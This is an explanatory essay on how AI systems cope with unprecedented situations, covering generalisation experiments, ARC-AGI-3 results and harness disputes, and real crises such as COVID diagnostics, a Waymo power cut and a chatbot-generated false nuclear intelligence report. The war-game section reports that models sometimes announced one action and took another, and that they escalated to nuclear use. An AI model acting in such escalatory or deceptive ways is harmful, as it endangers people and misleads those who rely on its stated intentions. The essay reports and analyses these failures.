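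The codebook task used 4,096 codebooks, each replacing 40 symbols with others. Suppose codebook 7 turns A into Q, B into X and C into M. The training data included codebook 7's full list of replacements, along with practice messages in codebook 7 that used A and B but never C. The network could later reproduce the list, including C, and it could encode C correctly with the list in its input. But when it had to encode messages made up entirely of symbols like C without the list in its input, it scored close to zero.

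In the reversal task, the network learned 20,000 invented facts and the reverse of 19,800 of them. Despite these examples, it scored close to zero on reversing the other 200.

The third task was closer to the rat experiments. A program moved through mazes containing 20 objects and learned to reach 15 of them on request. It often passed the other five but was never asked to go to them. When the researchers then asked for one of those five, it did much worse than with the others. Its score was still well above zero because it could sometimes find the object by wandering.

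Lampinen and colleagues then gave the networks something like the hippocampus in the theory of two learning systems, which co-author James McClelland had helped develop. Before each question, they put the relevant past episode back into the input, usually with a few irrelevant ones. The networks then did very well on the codebooks and reversals. In the mazes they improved significantly but remained well below their scores for familiar destinations. Irrelevant episodes alone didn't help, so the benefit came from the information in the relevant one.

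The networks also had to learn how to use a recalled episode. Some training documents for the reversal task gave a fact and its reverse together. A network trained without these documents scored only about 12% on the 200 reversed facts, even with the right episode in its input.

The researchers called the networks' memory an "oracle" because it always supplied a relevant episode. In one version of the maze task, they had to choose past routes that started near the program's current position. The experiment therefore shows that recalling the right event would help, but not that a system could find it. People also have difficulty finding the right event. Most of Gick and Holyoak's participants used the fortress story only after a hint, and the oracle provided the networks with the equivalent of that hint every time.

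The networks in this study were small, and larger models sometimes do better. In one earlier experiment, researchers trained a model on separate statements that a company called Latent AI makes the Pangolin chatbot and that Pangolin answers in German. When asked to reply as Latent's AI, the model sometimes answered in German. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that simple associations between the names could explain this, and point out that success rates in such studies are usually low. In their own tests, networks could also work out missing facts without the memory when the associations were strong, such as those between eagles, birds and wings.

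### Memory for models in use

Continual learning means that a model keeps learning after training without losing earlier skills. Most deployed language models don't do this. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the usual model as one that "gains nothing" from its work with users, and proposes training it on that experience.

One approach is to give the model a store of notes without changing its weights. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested this with Mistral Large on 97 tasks. Without a memory, the model succeeded in 6.4% of attempts. Notes from its own experience raised this to 10.3%, and notes from instruction to 17.0%. Of the 84 tasks it had never solved without a memory, it solved five using its own experience and 22 using instruction. But it succeeded on all four tries at only 3.1% of the tasks, the same as without a memory. Once it had found a solution,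 it kept it 88% of the time with notes from experience and 65% with notes from instruction. Using notes that a stronger model had built up, it succeeded in 28.9% of attempts, which is encouraging for a crisis in which one hospital has already learned something that others need.

Another approach is to update the model's weights while people are using it. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, built a system that stores each attempt and trains on it repeatedly, much as the hippocampus replays an event. They allowed the model only one attempt at each situation, since nobody can rerun a real event. The model performed better on later situations and forgot less than when the experience was left in the input, and replay was important for learning from few attempts. However, they tested the system on only one task.

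These systems can retain a lesson beyond a single conversation, which closes part of the gap. Finding the right past event when the new problem looks different, without being told which event to use, is harder than retaining the lesson. Low success rates on ordinary tasks and good results on a single task are weak evidence that deployed models can do this.

Lasting memory also brings a new risk, because the system can retain wrong lessons. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, recommends updating a copy of the system offline, checking it on old and new tasks and against safety limits, and releasing it only if it passes. In a fast-moving epidemic, those checks could delay a useful lesson by days. Without them, a mistaken conclusion about the first patient could affect the advice given to every doctor who uses the model afterwards.

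## People and AI models compared on tasks new to both

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of games to test whether AI models can learn from a few cases or are bound to their training data. A model that can learn from a few cases should be able to work out the rules of a game unlike any in its training data with about as much play as a person needs, while a model bound to that data should do badly. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the foundation defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

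The AI researcher François Chollet, who later co-founded the foundation, created ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule turns one grid into the other, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has the same format, but its rules involve more steps. People take about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. Both versions give the solver all the evidence at the start, whereas ARC-AGI-3 players have to find it by acting, as people usually do in a crisis.

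### Games without instructions

The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 squares. At each turn the player presses a key or clicks on a square, and nothing moves between turns. The player knows only that this is a game, that the goal is to win and which actions are available. They have to discover what the objects are, what the keys do and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine things the player learned in earlier ones.

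The designers wanted the games to require very little prior knowledge. Players need a few basic ideas, such as that objects persist and that some objects pursue goals, but the games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols. After the easy opening levels, random moves should almost never succeed.

Of the 135 games, 25 are public. ARC Prize uses another 55 to test commercial models and keeps the last 55 for a competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones, and their rules are deliberately different.

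ARC Prize tested its games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco. In a 90-minute session, each person played games they had never seen, with one attempt and about 20 minutes for each. They received $115 to $140 for taking part and $5 for every game they solved. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them completed every level.

ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. If each of ten players had a 20% chance of solving a game, there would be a 62% chance that at least two would succeed, so the game would probably stay in the set. In the public-game records in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), players succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

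### Counting actions

The score measures how much experience a player needs. For each level, h is the number of actions a typical successful person took, and a is the number the model took:

level score = (the smaller of h / a and 1.15)²

ARC Prize first set h at the second-best person's result. In April 2026 it changed this to the median, so that one lucky player couldn't set the standard. If four people complete a level in 8, 9, 10 and 14 actions, h is 10, the higher of the two middle values. The paper's text gives the maximum level score as 115%, although its formula allows 1.15², or about 132%.

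Later levels count for more. The paper explains the rule with five levels, so this invented example does too:

| Level | Person's actions (h) | Model's actions (a) | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 25% | 2 | 50 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 3 | 75 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 6.25% | 4 | 25 |
| 5 | 30 | Not completed | 0% | 5 | 0 |

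The weights add up to 15, so the model scores 250 / 15, or 16.7%, for this game. The score is low even though the model completed four of the five levels, because squaring the ratio increases the penalty for wasted actions. A final cap stops a model from making up for unfinished levels by being very quick on the others. The overall result is the average across all games.

Only actions in the game count, so a model can reason between moves for any length of time and at any cost. The best run so far cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) estimates that the organization paid people about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

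### From 0.50% to 99.9%

These are commercial models' best scores on the 55 hidden games. The July figure comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the March figure uses the scoring rule as revised in April.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
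| September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) lists some of what the harness controls in these games: whether the model receives each screen as an image or a grid of symbols, how much the model can remember, and which tools it can use.

ARC Prize's standard harness works the same way for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's input. It also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets too long.

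ARC Prize tested the same model with both harnesses, so the difference between 62.7% and 99.9% isn't a gain over time. The like-for-like gain, from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months, is still very large. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the standard harness.

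OpenAI had objected to the standard harness in July. Its paper *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model still had its recent moves and brief notes. When OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

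The Decoder reported ARC Prize's reply that a standard method, without any company's special settings, keeps the comparison fair. That is a good reason to use the standard method for ranking models. But people playing the games can remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so OpenAI has the better argument for comparing models with people. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

The same argument doesn't justify a harness designed around these particular games. In *Schema* (2026), the harness has an AI model write a program that simulates each game and check the program's predictions against what happens. This raised scores on the public games from 1.2–20.2% to 86.1–99.2%. *Schema* concludes that the models already had the ability and needed the right harness to use it. But some of the improvement may be due to the people who worked out a good way to play.

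Such help can work unevenly. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that researchers at Duke University developed using three public games. On one game outside those three, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on another the score stayed at 0%.

A harness can also help without retaining anything from one game to the next. *Continual-ARC* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 25.8% of levels alone and 65.8% with a harness, whether or not the researchers wiped the harness's stored notes. The notes saved some effort on games the model had already seen, but none on unfamiliar games held back for testing.

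### What people say while they play

In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they played the 25 public games. They recruited paid participants online and gave them a practice game. Those who completed it could play three more games, with up to an hour for each. A reminder appeared if they stopped talking for about ten seconds. The researchers analysed 144 completed games by 64 people and compared them with public records of AI models, including 119 successful games in which models used one of three harnesses.

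Players often began with a guess based on something familiar. One took an object for a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, but dropped the idea when it didn't behave like one. Another guessed that drawing a yellow pattern would teleport the character, and it did. When the character later arrived somewhere unexpected, the player tried other patterns and suggested that the character's size might matter. A third thought a shape had to enter another shape before its length could change, then found that clicking on its end was enough. Like the lieutenant in the burning house, these players corrected themselves because they had expected something specific and it didn't happen.

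| What Liu and colleagues found | People | Models with a harness |
|---|---|---|
| Games in which the player used a familiar comparison | 26% | 22% |
| Games in which the player described a rule only roughly | 50% | 14% |
| Information-seeking actions that tested a hypothesis | 49% | 49% |
| Information-seeking actions that explored without a hypothesis | 41% | 11% |
| Wrong beliefs about rules that the player later corrected | 11 of 15 | 451 of 593 |

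People often managed with a rough idea. One player noticed that an enemy followed their character's path, and planned to lead it on a detour without working out how far behind it stayed. In the same game, a model recorded a patrolling enemy's route as five exact positions and a cycle of eight moves.

About a third of the models' information-seeking actions combined several purposes, so the models may have explored without a hypothesis more often than the reported 11%. The models' 593 wrong beliefs don't show that they were wrong more often than people, because models write down explicit claims while people leave much of their thinking unsaid. Both people and models corrected about three quarters of the wrong beliefs that the researchers could identify.

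Models with a harness seemed to learn faster than people. They recognised a rule an average of 24 actions after it first took effect, compared with 91 for people. But the researchers had told people that detailed commentary mattered more than speed. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also did much of the labelling, but the researchers checked 100 of its judgements about when players had recognised a rule and found 97 correct.

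The records also support OpenAI's complaint about memory. With the standard harness, Astra later lost track of 55 of the 221 rules it had recognised, compared with 4 of 132 with the Provider Adapter. This comparison is tentative because the Adapter's public records show less of what the model had understood.

The study's biggest limitation is that it includes only games that people finished, so it shows how successful players recover from a wrong idea but not how often a wrong idea makes someone give up. This matters for comparing people with machines because most attempts in ARC Prize's own tests of the public games failed.

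### Is the gap closing?

The main evidence that the gap between people and AI models is closing comes from the hidden games. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected that even models able to solve a game would need far more exploration than people, but Astra did not. In a statement published by OpenAI, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, said that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

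The human baseline leaves out people who failed a level, so it is harder to beat than the average player's score. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. Astra scored 62.7% on the harder hidden games, even with the standard harness. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but its estimate is consistent with the number of people who failed. These results are strong evidence that a model can handle cases that are not much like those it trained on.

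Sceptics reply that the games may have been less new to the models than to the people, because AI companies can generate many similar games and train models on them. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that something like this happened with the earlier tests. While solving an ARC-AGI-2 task, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's numbering of colours, although its instructions didn't mention the benchmark or the numbering. According to The Decoder, targeted data and reinforcement learning are plausible reasons for Claude Opus 5's jump in July, but Anthropic hasn't explained it.

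If that is what happened, the models may have learned how to learn this kind of game, as Lake and Baroni's small network did with invented words. That would still be a real ability, but it might not help them in other kinds of situations.

Training on the public games alone probably doesn't explain Astra's result. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) describes a small system that trained on all 25 public games and then scored only 0.20 on half of the hidden competition games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports an official score of 16.53 for another competition system. Competitors have to work offline, with open models and a nine-hour limit, so these scores are weak evidence about the best commercial models. But they do show that good results on the public games can be misleading, as one entrant also told ARC Prize (2026).

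Sceptics have a better argument in the earlier history. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1. The same model scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3. The harness may explain part of the difference, but skill at one kind of unfamiliar puzzle didn't guarantee skill at another.

The games also leave out much of what makes a crisis difficult. Nothing happens while the player thinks, the rules stay fixed, the display isn't designed to deceive, and players can restart a level after a mistake. ARC Prize itself says that the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and that it isn't claiming Astra is AGI. The scoring also counts a reckless action the same as a careful one. A player can safely click on a strange object to find out what it does, but a doctor can't test an unfamiliar drug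 on patients that way.

### A result that would decide it

The most useful evidence would be a model's first score on a new kind of test that appeared after the model did. The model and its harness would have to stay unchanged, and the harness should contain no advice about how to play. People and models would each get one attempt, and the scores would include failed attempts.

If Astra or a later model matched people under these conditions, targeted training would no longer be a good explanation. If its score fell back to a few per cent while people did about as well as before, the sceptics would be right that the model had mainly learned one family of games. Fifty-five games would be enough to tell these results apart. If the designers drew the games independently, Hoeffding's inequality gives at least a 95% chance that the measured average would be within about 18 percentage points of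 the true average for games of that kind.

Liu and colleagues suggest games with rules that defy common sense and effects that appear only after a delay. To learn more about crises, designers could also set a time limit, make some of the displayed information false and include moves that end the game permanently. The score would then have to count the damage a player does while learning, as well as the number of actions.

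## What happened when AI systems met real crises

Hospitals, taxi companies and armies have used AI systems in real crises, and some of these systems failed badly. They may have failed because the situation was new, but an AI system can also fail because its developers used poor data or because nobody checked its answers. We can attribute a failure to novelty only if we have some reason to think the same system would have worked in ordinary times.

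### COVID-19 on X-rays and scans

In early 2020, many hospitals had too few laboratory tests for the new virus. Researchers hurried to build programs that could diagnose COVID-19 from chest X-rays and CT scans, or predict which patients would become seriously ill.

Hardly any of the machine-learning programs built to detect COVID-19 or predict its course were usable. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19*, found 2,212 papers from the first nine months of 2020. Only 62 were relevant and described their methods well enough for a full review, and none of the programs in those papers was fit for use with patients.

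Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, a review they first published in April 2020 and kept updating. In the last version, they assessed 606 attempts to build or test a model that predicts who will catch the virus or how ill a patient will become. They judged 545 of these to have a high risk of bias, so their reported accuracy was probably too high, and only 29 to have a low risk. Two thirds used too few patients.

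Many of the faults had nothing to do with the virus. For example, several teams took their X-rays of ordinary pneumonia from a collection that covered only children aged one to five, while their COVID-19 X-rays came from adults. A program could score well just by telling children from adults. Other teams merged public collections that shared some images, so a program might be tested on an image it had trained on.

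DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) demonstrated the effect in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They trained programs to detect COVID-19 in X-rays, using the kind of data other teams had used. When comparing a patient who had COVID-19 with one who didn't, the programs ranked the patient with COVID-19 higher over 99% of the time on images from the same sources as the training data, but only about 70% of the time on images from other hospitals. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The programs had partly relied on text printed on the X-rays and the position of patients' shoulders.

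Poor data and poor methods explain most of these failures, since researchers could make the same mistakes with a familiar disease. A better-run project supports this. Knight, Ho and colleagues (2020) used records of 35,463 patients in British hospitals to build the 4C Mortality Score, a simple score based on eight facts such as age, breathing rate and oxygen level. When they tested it on 22,361 patients admitted in the following weeks, it ranked a patient who died as higher-risk than one who survived 77% of the time. A machine-learning model built from the same records did only slightly better.

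The disease was just as new for Knight and colleagues, but they had far more data. They had to wait for it, because their first set of patients ran to 20 May, after the worst of Britain's first wave. So novelty mattered mainly because it left researchers without good data in the weeks when doctors most wanted help.

### Shoppers and forecasts

Novelty was more clearly to blame when the pandemic changed how people shop. Many retailers use programs that predict demand from past sales and decide how much to order. The journalist Will Douglas Heaven reported in *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models* (2020) that products such as face masks and hand sanitiser filled Amazon's list of top searches in several countries in less than a week. Bulk orders disrupted the stock-control program of a company supplying sauces to shops in India, and the company needed help to fix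 it.

These programs had worked until the relation they had learned between past and future sales stopped holding, which is called concept shift. Staff then had to correct the programs. But Heaven relied on the accounts of a few firms, so we can't tell how common such failures were or how much they cost.

Forecasts of the epidemic itself are harder to interpret. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) compared 27 models, not all of them based on machine learning, that forecast COVID-19 deaths in the United States. Forecasts made 20 weeks ahead had errors three to five times as large as those made one week ahead. Governments and the public were changing their behaviour in response to the outbreak, which would make longer-range forecasts worse, but such forecasts are usually worse anyway, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the error came from changed behaviour.

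### Robotaxis in a power cut

Waymo programs its driverless taxis to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. When a car's software is uncertain, it may request confirmation from a remote worker that the car can go, and the car waits for the reply. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across a large area.

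The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but they sent remote workers far more requests than usual, and the workers fell behind. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams, and over 96% ended when the car drove on by itself.

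The city gave its own account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also presents the views of the fire, police and emergency departments. The table combines the two accounts.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 pm | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
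| About 3 pm | Waymo starts to recall some cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |

Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. The mayor eventually contacted the company himself. SFMTA identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved, but the city counted at least four and thinks the true number was higher because its staff had more urgent work than keeping records.

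In the power cut that Waymo called "a novel challenge", the new part was how many cars needed help at once. The cars could usually recognise a dark traffic light and had a rule for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that remote workers can answer 100 requests an hour. If 90 arrive each hour, the cars hardly wait. If 150 arrive, the queue grows by 50 an hour, so after two hours it holds 100 requests and a car that asks for help waits an hour. Asking for help is cautious for one car, but when hundreds of cars do it together, they can block a city.

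Stanford CIS, a law school centre that studies technology, points out that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so someone might have had to free them in a particular order. That is hard for a system that handles each car separately.

The city replied to Waymo that power cuts and earthquakes are certain to happen and that companies should plan for them. It also had evidence of an earlier problem on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the same hotline without getting an effective response. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks when its service was new and was still adapting them to a larger fleet. So this was mainly a failure of planning. The cars' software coped with most of the dark traffic lights, but the company hadn't prepared for so many at once.

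Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for help less often. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo apologised at a city hearing and agreed that the city relied too much on emergency workers to move the company's cars. New state rules followed in April 2026. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* reports that companies must now answer emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds and that officials can close an area to driverless cars in an emergency. The rule on closing areas wasn't a response to the power cut, since California DMV, the state's motor vehicle department, had already put it in an earlier draft.

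Waymo may have drawn too narrow a lesson. After an earthquake, the cars might send thousands of requests about rubble or closed bridges, which an alert for dark traffic lights wouldn't detect. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes an earlier case like this, in which the cars kept driving into motorway roadworks even after the company had tried to fix the problem. Roadworks are common, so these failures can happen in familiar situations too.

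### The report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military. It warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. That September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the report was false and that an analyst had used a chatbot to produce it. They relied on unnamed sources, four according to other outlets. Neither the Pentagon nor the command where the intelligence originated answered CNN's questions.

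The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* summarises an account from CNN's sources. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot details from a ship's cargo list, other public information and classified intercepts. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into an intelligence report. Armed troops were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air, when officials looked more closely at the evidence and found the mistake.

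One source said the report "almost started a war", but that is one person's judgement of what China would have done. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

The error looks like a failure of checking rather than a result of novelty. The war was new, but working out what a ship is carrying from its documents is routine intelligence work. We can't rule out that an unusual item on the list confused the chatbot, because nobody has published what it read or wrote. But more experienced analysts caught the error by checking the underlying information, so the military already had what it needed to avoid the mistake.

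A claim like this needs checking even in calm times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one ship in 10,000 carries nuclear components, and that a chatbot always spots them but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other ships. Out of 10,000 ships, it would flag about 11, and only one of those would be carrying nuclear components. Without other evidence against the ship, an officer who trusted the flag would usually be wrong.

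The second use of AI probably made the error harder to see. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes that military decision-makers are used to trusting documents in this format. A chatbot's guess looked the same as a conclusion several analysts had argued over. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that, according to officials who spoke to CNN, the government has no single standard for verifying these tools' output. Several of CNN's sources also thought younger analysts trusted the tools too readily.

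Laboratory research suggests that the analyst's mistake wasn't unusual. Defense One (2026) describes a Wharton business school study in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the answers. Some went along with an answer even when they knew it was wrong. War adds time pressure, but people also do this outside war.

### Chatbots on breaking news

Many people now ask a chatbot about an event while it is still happening. The chatbot was trained before the event, so it has to search the web and use what it finds. If models can learn from their input, this should be enough for it to answer well, as long as the search finds accurate information.

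For the 2025 European Broadcasting Union and BBC report *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, then judged about 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31%, and 20% had major factual errors, including out-of-date information. Some assistants named Francis as the current pope weeks after he had died and Leo XIV had replaced him.

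The pope example looks like the failure that sceptics expect, in which an old fact from training overrides a new one. But most of the problems involved sources, and an assistant can misattribute a quotation about an old event as easily as one about a new event. The study also didn't compare the assistants with people, and journalists' early reports contain mistakes too. The tested assistants date from mid-2025, so today's may do better. When the BBC repeated its own part of the test, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% to 37% within months.

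NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested something closer to a crisis by asking ten chatbots about false claims then spreading online. In August 2025, the chatbots repeated the false claim 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard attributes both changes to the chatbots gaining web search, which let them answer questions about recent events but led them to draw on unreliable sites.

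During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, whether an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport was real. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab studied about 130,000 of Grok's posts and found that it sometimes confirmed the damage and sometimes denied it, and placed the airport in different cities. Accurate reports were scarce and copies of the fake were widespread. A person relying on the same search results could have been fooled too, although a careful one might have said it was too early to tell.

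### Simulated international crises

Nobody can safely test how an AI adviser would behave in a real nuclear crisis, so researchers use war games. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At each turn, a model reasoned about its opponent, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the 21 games, and no model surrendered.

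That is alarming, but we don't know what it means for real decisions. The models may have treated the exercise as a game to win. Payne also didn't have people play the same games for comparison. No country has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, but people might also be more willing to use one in a war game, where nobody dies.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared how 214 national security experts and older OpenAI models responded to the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. Overall, the models' choices were quite similar to the experts', but the models differed on particular actions and could be more aggressive. The results depended on which model the researchers used and how they instructed it.

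The models may have been aggressive because they followed a familiar pattern too closely, rather than because the situation was new. Books and articles about the Cold War are full of imagined nuclear exchanges. If so, the models' error resembles that of the American officials who treated Vietnam as another Korea. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing a scenario that closely follows Cold War writing with one that has the same stakes in an unfamiliar setting.

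### Where AI helped early

AI also helped people respond to COVID-19, before most of the failed diagnostic programs appeared. HealthMap, an automated system at Boston Children's Hospital, scans news and social media for signs of disease. On 30 December 2019 it sent an alert about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. But it rated the alert only three out of five for seriousness, and human editors at ProMED, another outbreak-reporting service, published a more detailed warning about half an hour later. It mattered little that the virus was new, because a cluster of unexplained pneumonia is the kind of report such systems look for.

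The arthritis drug baricitinib is a stronger example. BenevolentAI, a British company, had software that links drugs, proteins and diseases using the scientific literature. Its researchers used it to look for approved drugs that might stop the new virus from entering lung cells. One route was to block a protein called AAK1. The software's database had 378 drugs and compounds that do this, of which 47 were approved medicines and six blocked the protein strongly. The researchers then picked baricitinib because patients could take it safely at a high enough dose and it might also reduce inflammation. Richardson, Griffin and colleagues published the suggestion in *The Lancet* on 4 February 2020, five weeks after China reported the outbreak.

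Doctors then tested baricitinib in the RECOVERY trial of 8,156 hospital patients. Of those who received the drug, 12% died within 28 days, compared with 14% of those who didn't. The World Health Organization recommended it for severe cases in January 2022. The benefit may have come mainly from reducing inflammation, in which case the software helped identify an effective drug for a partly mistaken reason. Doctors were also trying other anti-inflammatory drugs and might eventually have tried baricitinib without the software. The software had no data on how patients with the new disease responded to treatment, but it could still help because the virus used parts of the body that scientists already understood.

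Disasters allow a more direct test, because researchers can leave whole events out of training. Zhang, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Towards reliable multimodal disaster severity assessment through preference optimization*, trained a model to rate damage from social-media posts and raised its accuracy from 73.64% to 78.29%. That is useful progress, but an average score doesn't show how accurately the model would rate damage in an unfamiliar disaster.

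In *Multi-Hazard and Spatial Transferability of a CNN for Automated Building Damage Assessment*, Valentijn, Margutti and colleagues (2020) tested whether a neural network could assess building damage from a disaster it hadn't been trained on. They used satellite pictures of 175,289 buildings hit by 13 disasters, including hurricanes, floods, tsunamis and volcanic eruptions. The network performed well overall, but much better on some disasters than others, and neither the type of disaster nor the region explained the difference. A rescue team therefore couldn't have known beforehand how well it would work on a new disaster.

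Training the model on the new disaster itself can avoid that uncertainty. After a tornado hit Rolling Fork, Mississippi, in March 2023, Robinson, Nsutezo and colleagues did this with the American Red Cross. People marked examples of damaged and undamaged buildings in the new satellite pictures, and the researchers trained a model on them. The whole process took less than two hours per picture. Later surveys on the ground showed that 86% of the buildings the model marked as damaged really were, and that it had found 80% of all the damaged buildings. This tornado was new to the model, though tornadoes are not a new kind of event, and a modest amount of labelled data from the first hours was enough to reach that accuracy.

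### What gets reported

These cases can't show how often AI fails in a crisis. Journalists wrote about the stopped robotaxis, not the thousands of junctions that the cars crossed without trouble. The ship story has the same problem. According to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*, more than 1.3 million US military personnel used the Pentagon's own AI platform in its first five months and sent it tens of millions of requests. An error rate can't be calculated from one known near miss among so many uses, especially since outsiders don't know how many other mistakes went unnoticed or whether the near miss involved this platform.

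Reports of success are also selective, because companies announce the outbreak they spotted or the drug that worked and rarely list their false alarms. The COVID-19 reviews and the test of news assistants are better evidence because the researchers decided what to count before they knew the results, but they counted faults rather than harm to people.

The cases suggest that the gap between familiar and unfamiliar situations matters in practice, but often indirectly. Only the retail programs seem to have failed simply because the world had changed. More often, the new event removed something that normally prevents or catches mistakes, such as good data on patients, spare remote workers or time to check a report. The clearest successes came where people could still check the results, doctors by running a trial and the Red Cross by surveying the buildings. A model that learned new games as quickly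 as people do would still depend on such checks, because it couldn't shorten a dispatcher's wait on hold or make an officer read the cargo list.

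## Whether and how to use AI when a crisis is new

Hospitals, cities and armies have to decide before the next crisis how much they will leave to AI systems. They have four main options: keep AI out of decisions in unprecedented situations, let it act until a case looks new and then hand over to people, use it only to advise people, or let it act even when a case looks new. The choice depends largely on whether a system can tell that a case is unlike its training data, whether people can take over when it detects one, and whether anyone can undo a mistake.

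### Four positions

The best argument for keeping AI out of a new crisis is that a good record on old cases doesn't guarantee a good record on new ones. A program can also make the same mistake everywhere at once. If 200 hospitals use one program that misreads a new disease, they all get the same wrong answer, whereas 200 doctors would probably make different mistakes and might notice that they disagreed. The International Committee of the Red Cross took this position on weapons in 2021, when it called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

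Tane (2026) argues in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* that AI should act first when a company's software fails, and call an engineer only for something "genuinely novel". Engineers now get woken at night by alarms that are mostly trivial, while companies ignore weak warning signs because checking them would take too much of the engineers' time. An AI agent (a model that can take actions as well as answer questions) could check every warning, fix the familiar faults and give the engineer the evidence on the rest. Tane is building a company on this idea, so he stands to gain from it.

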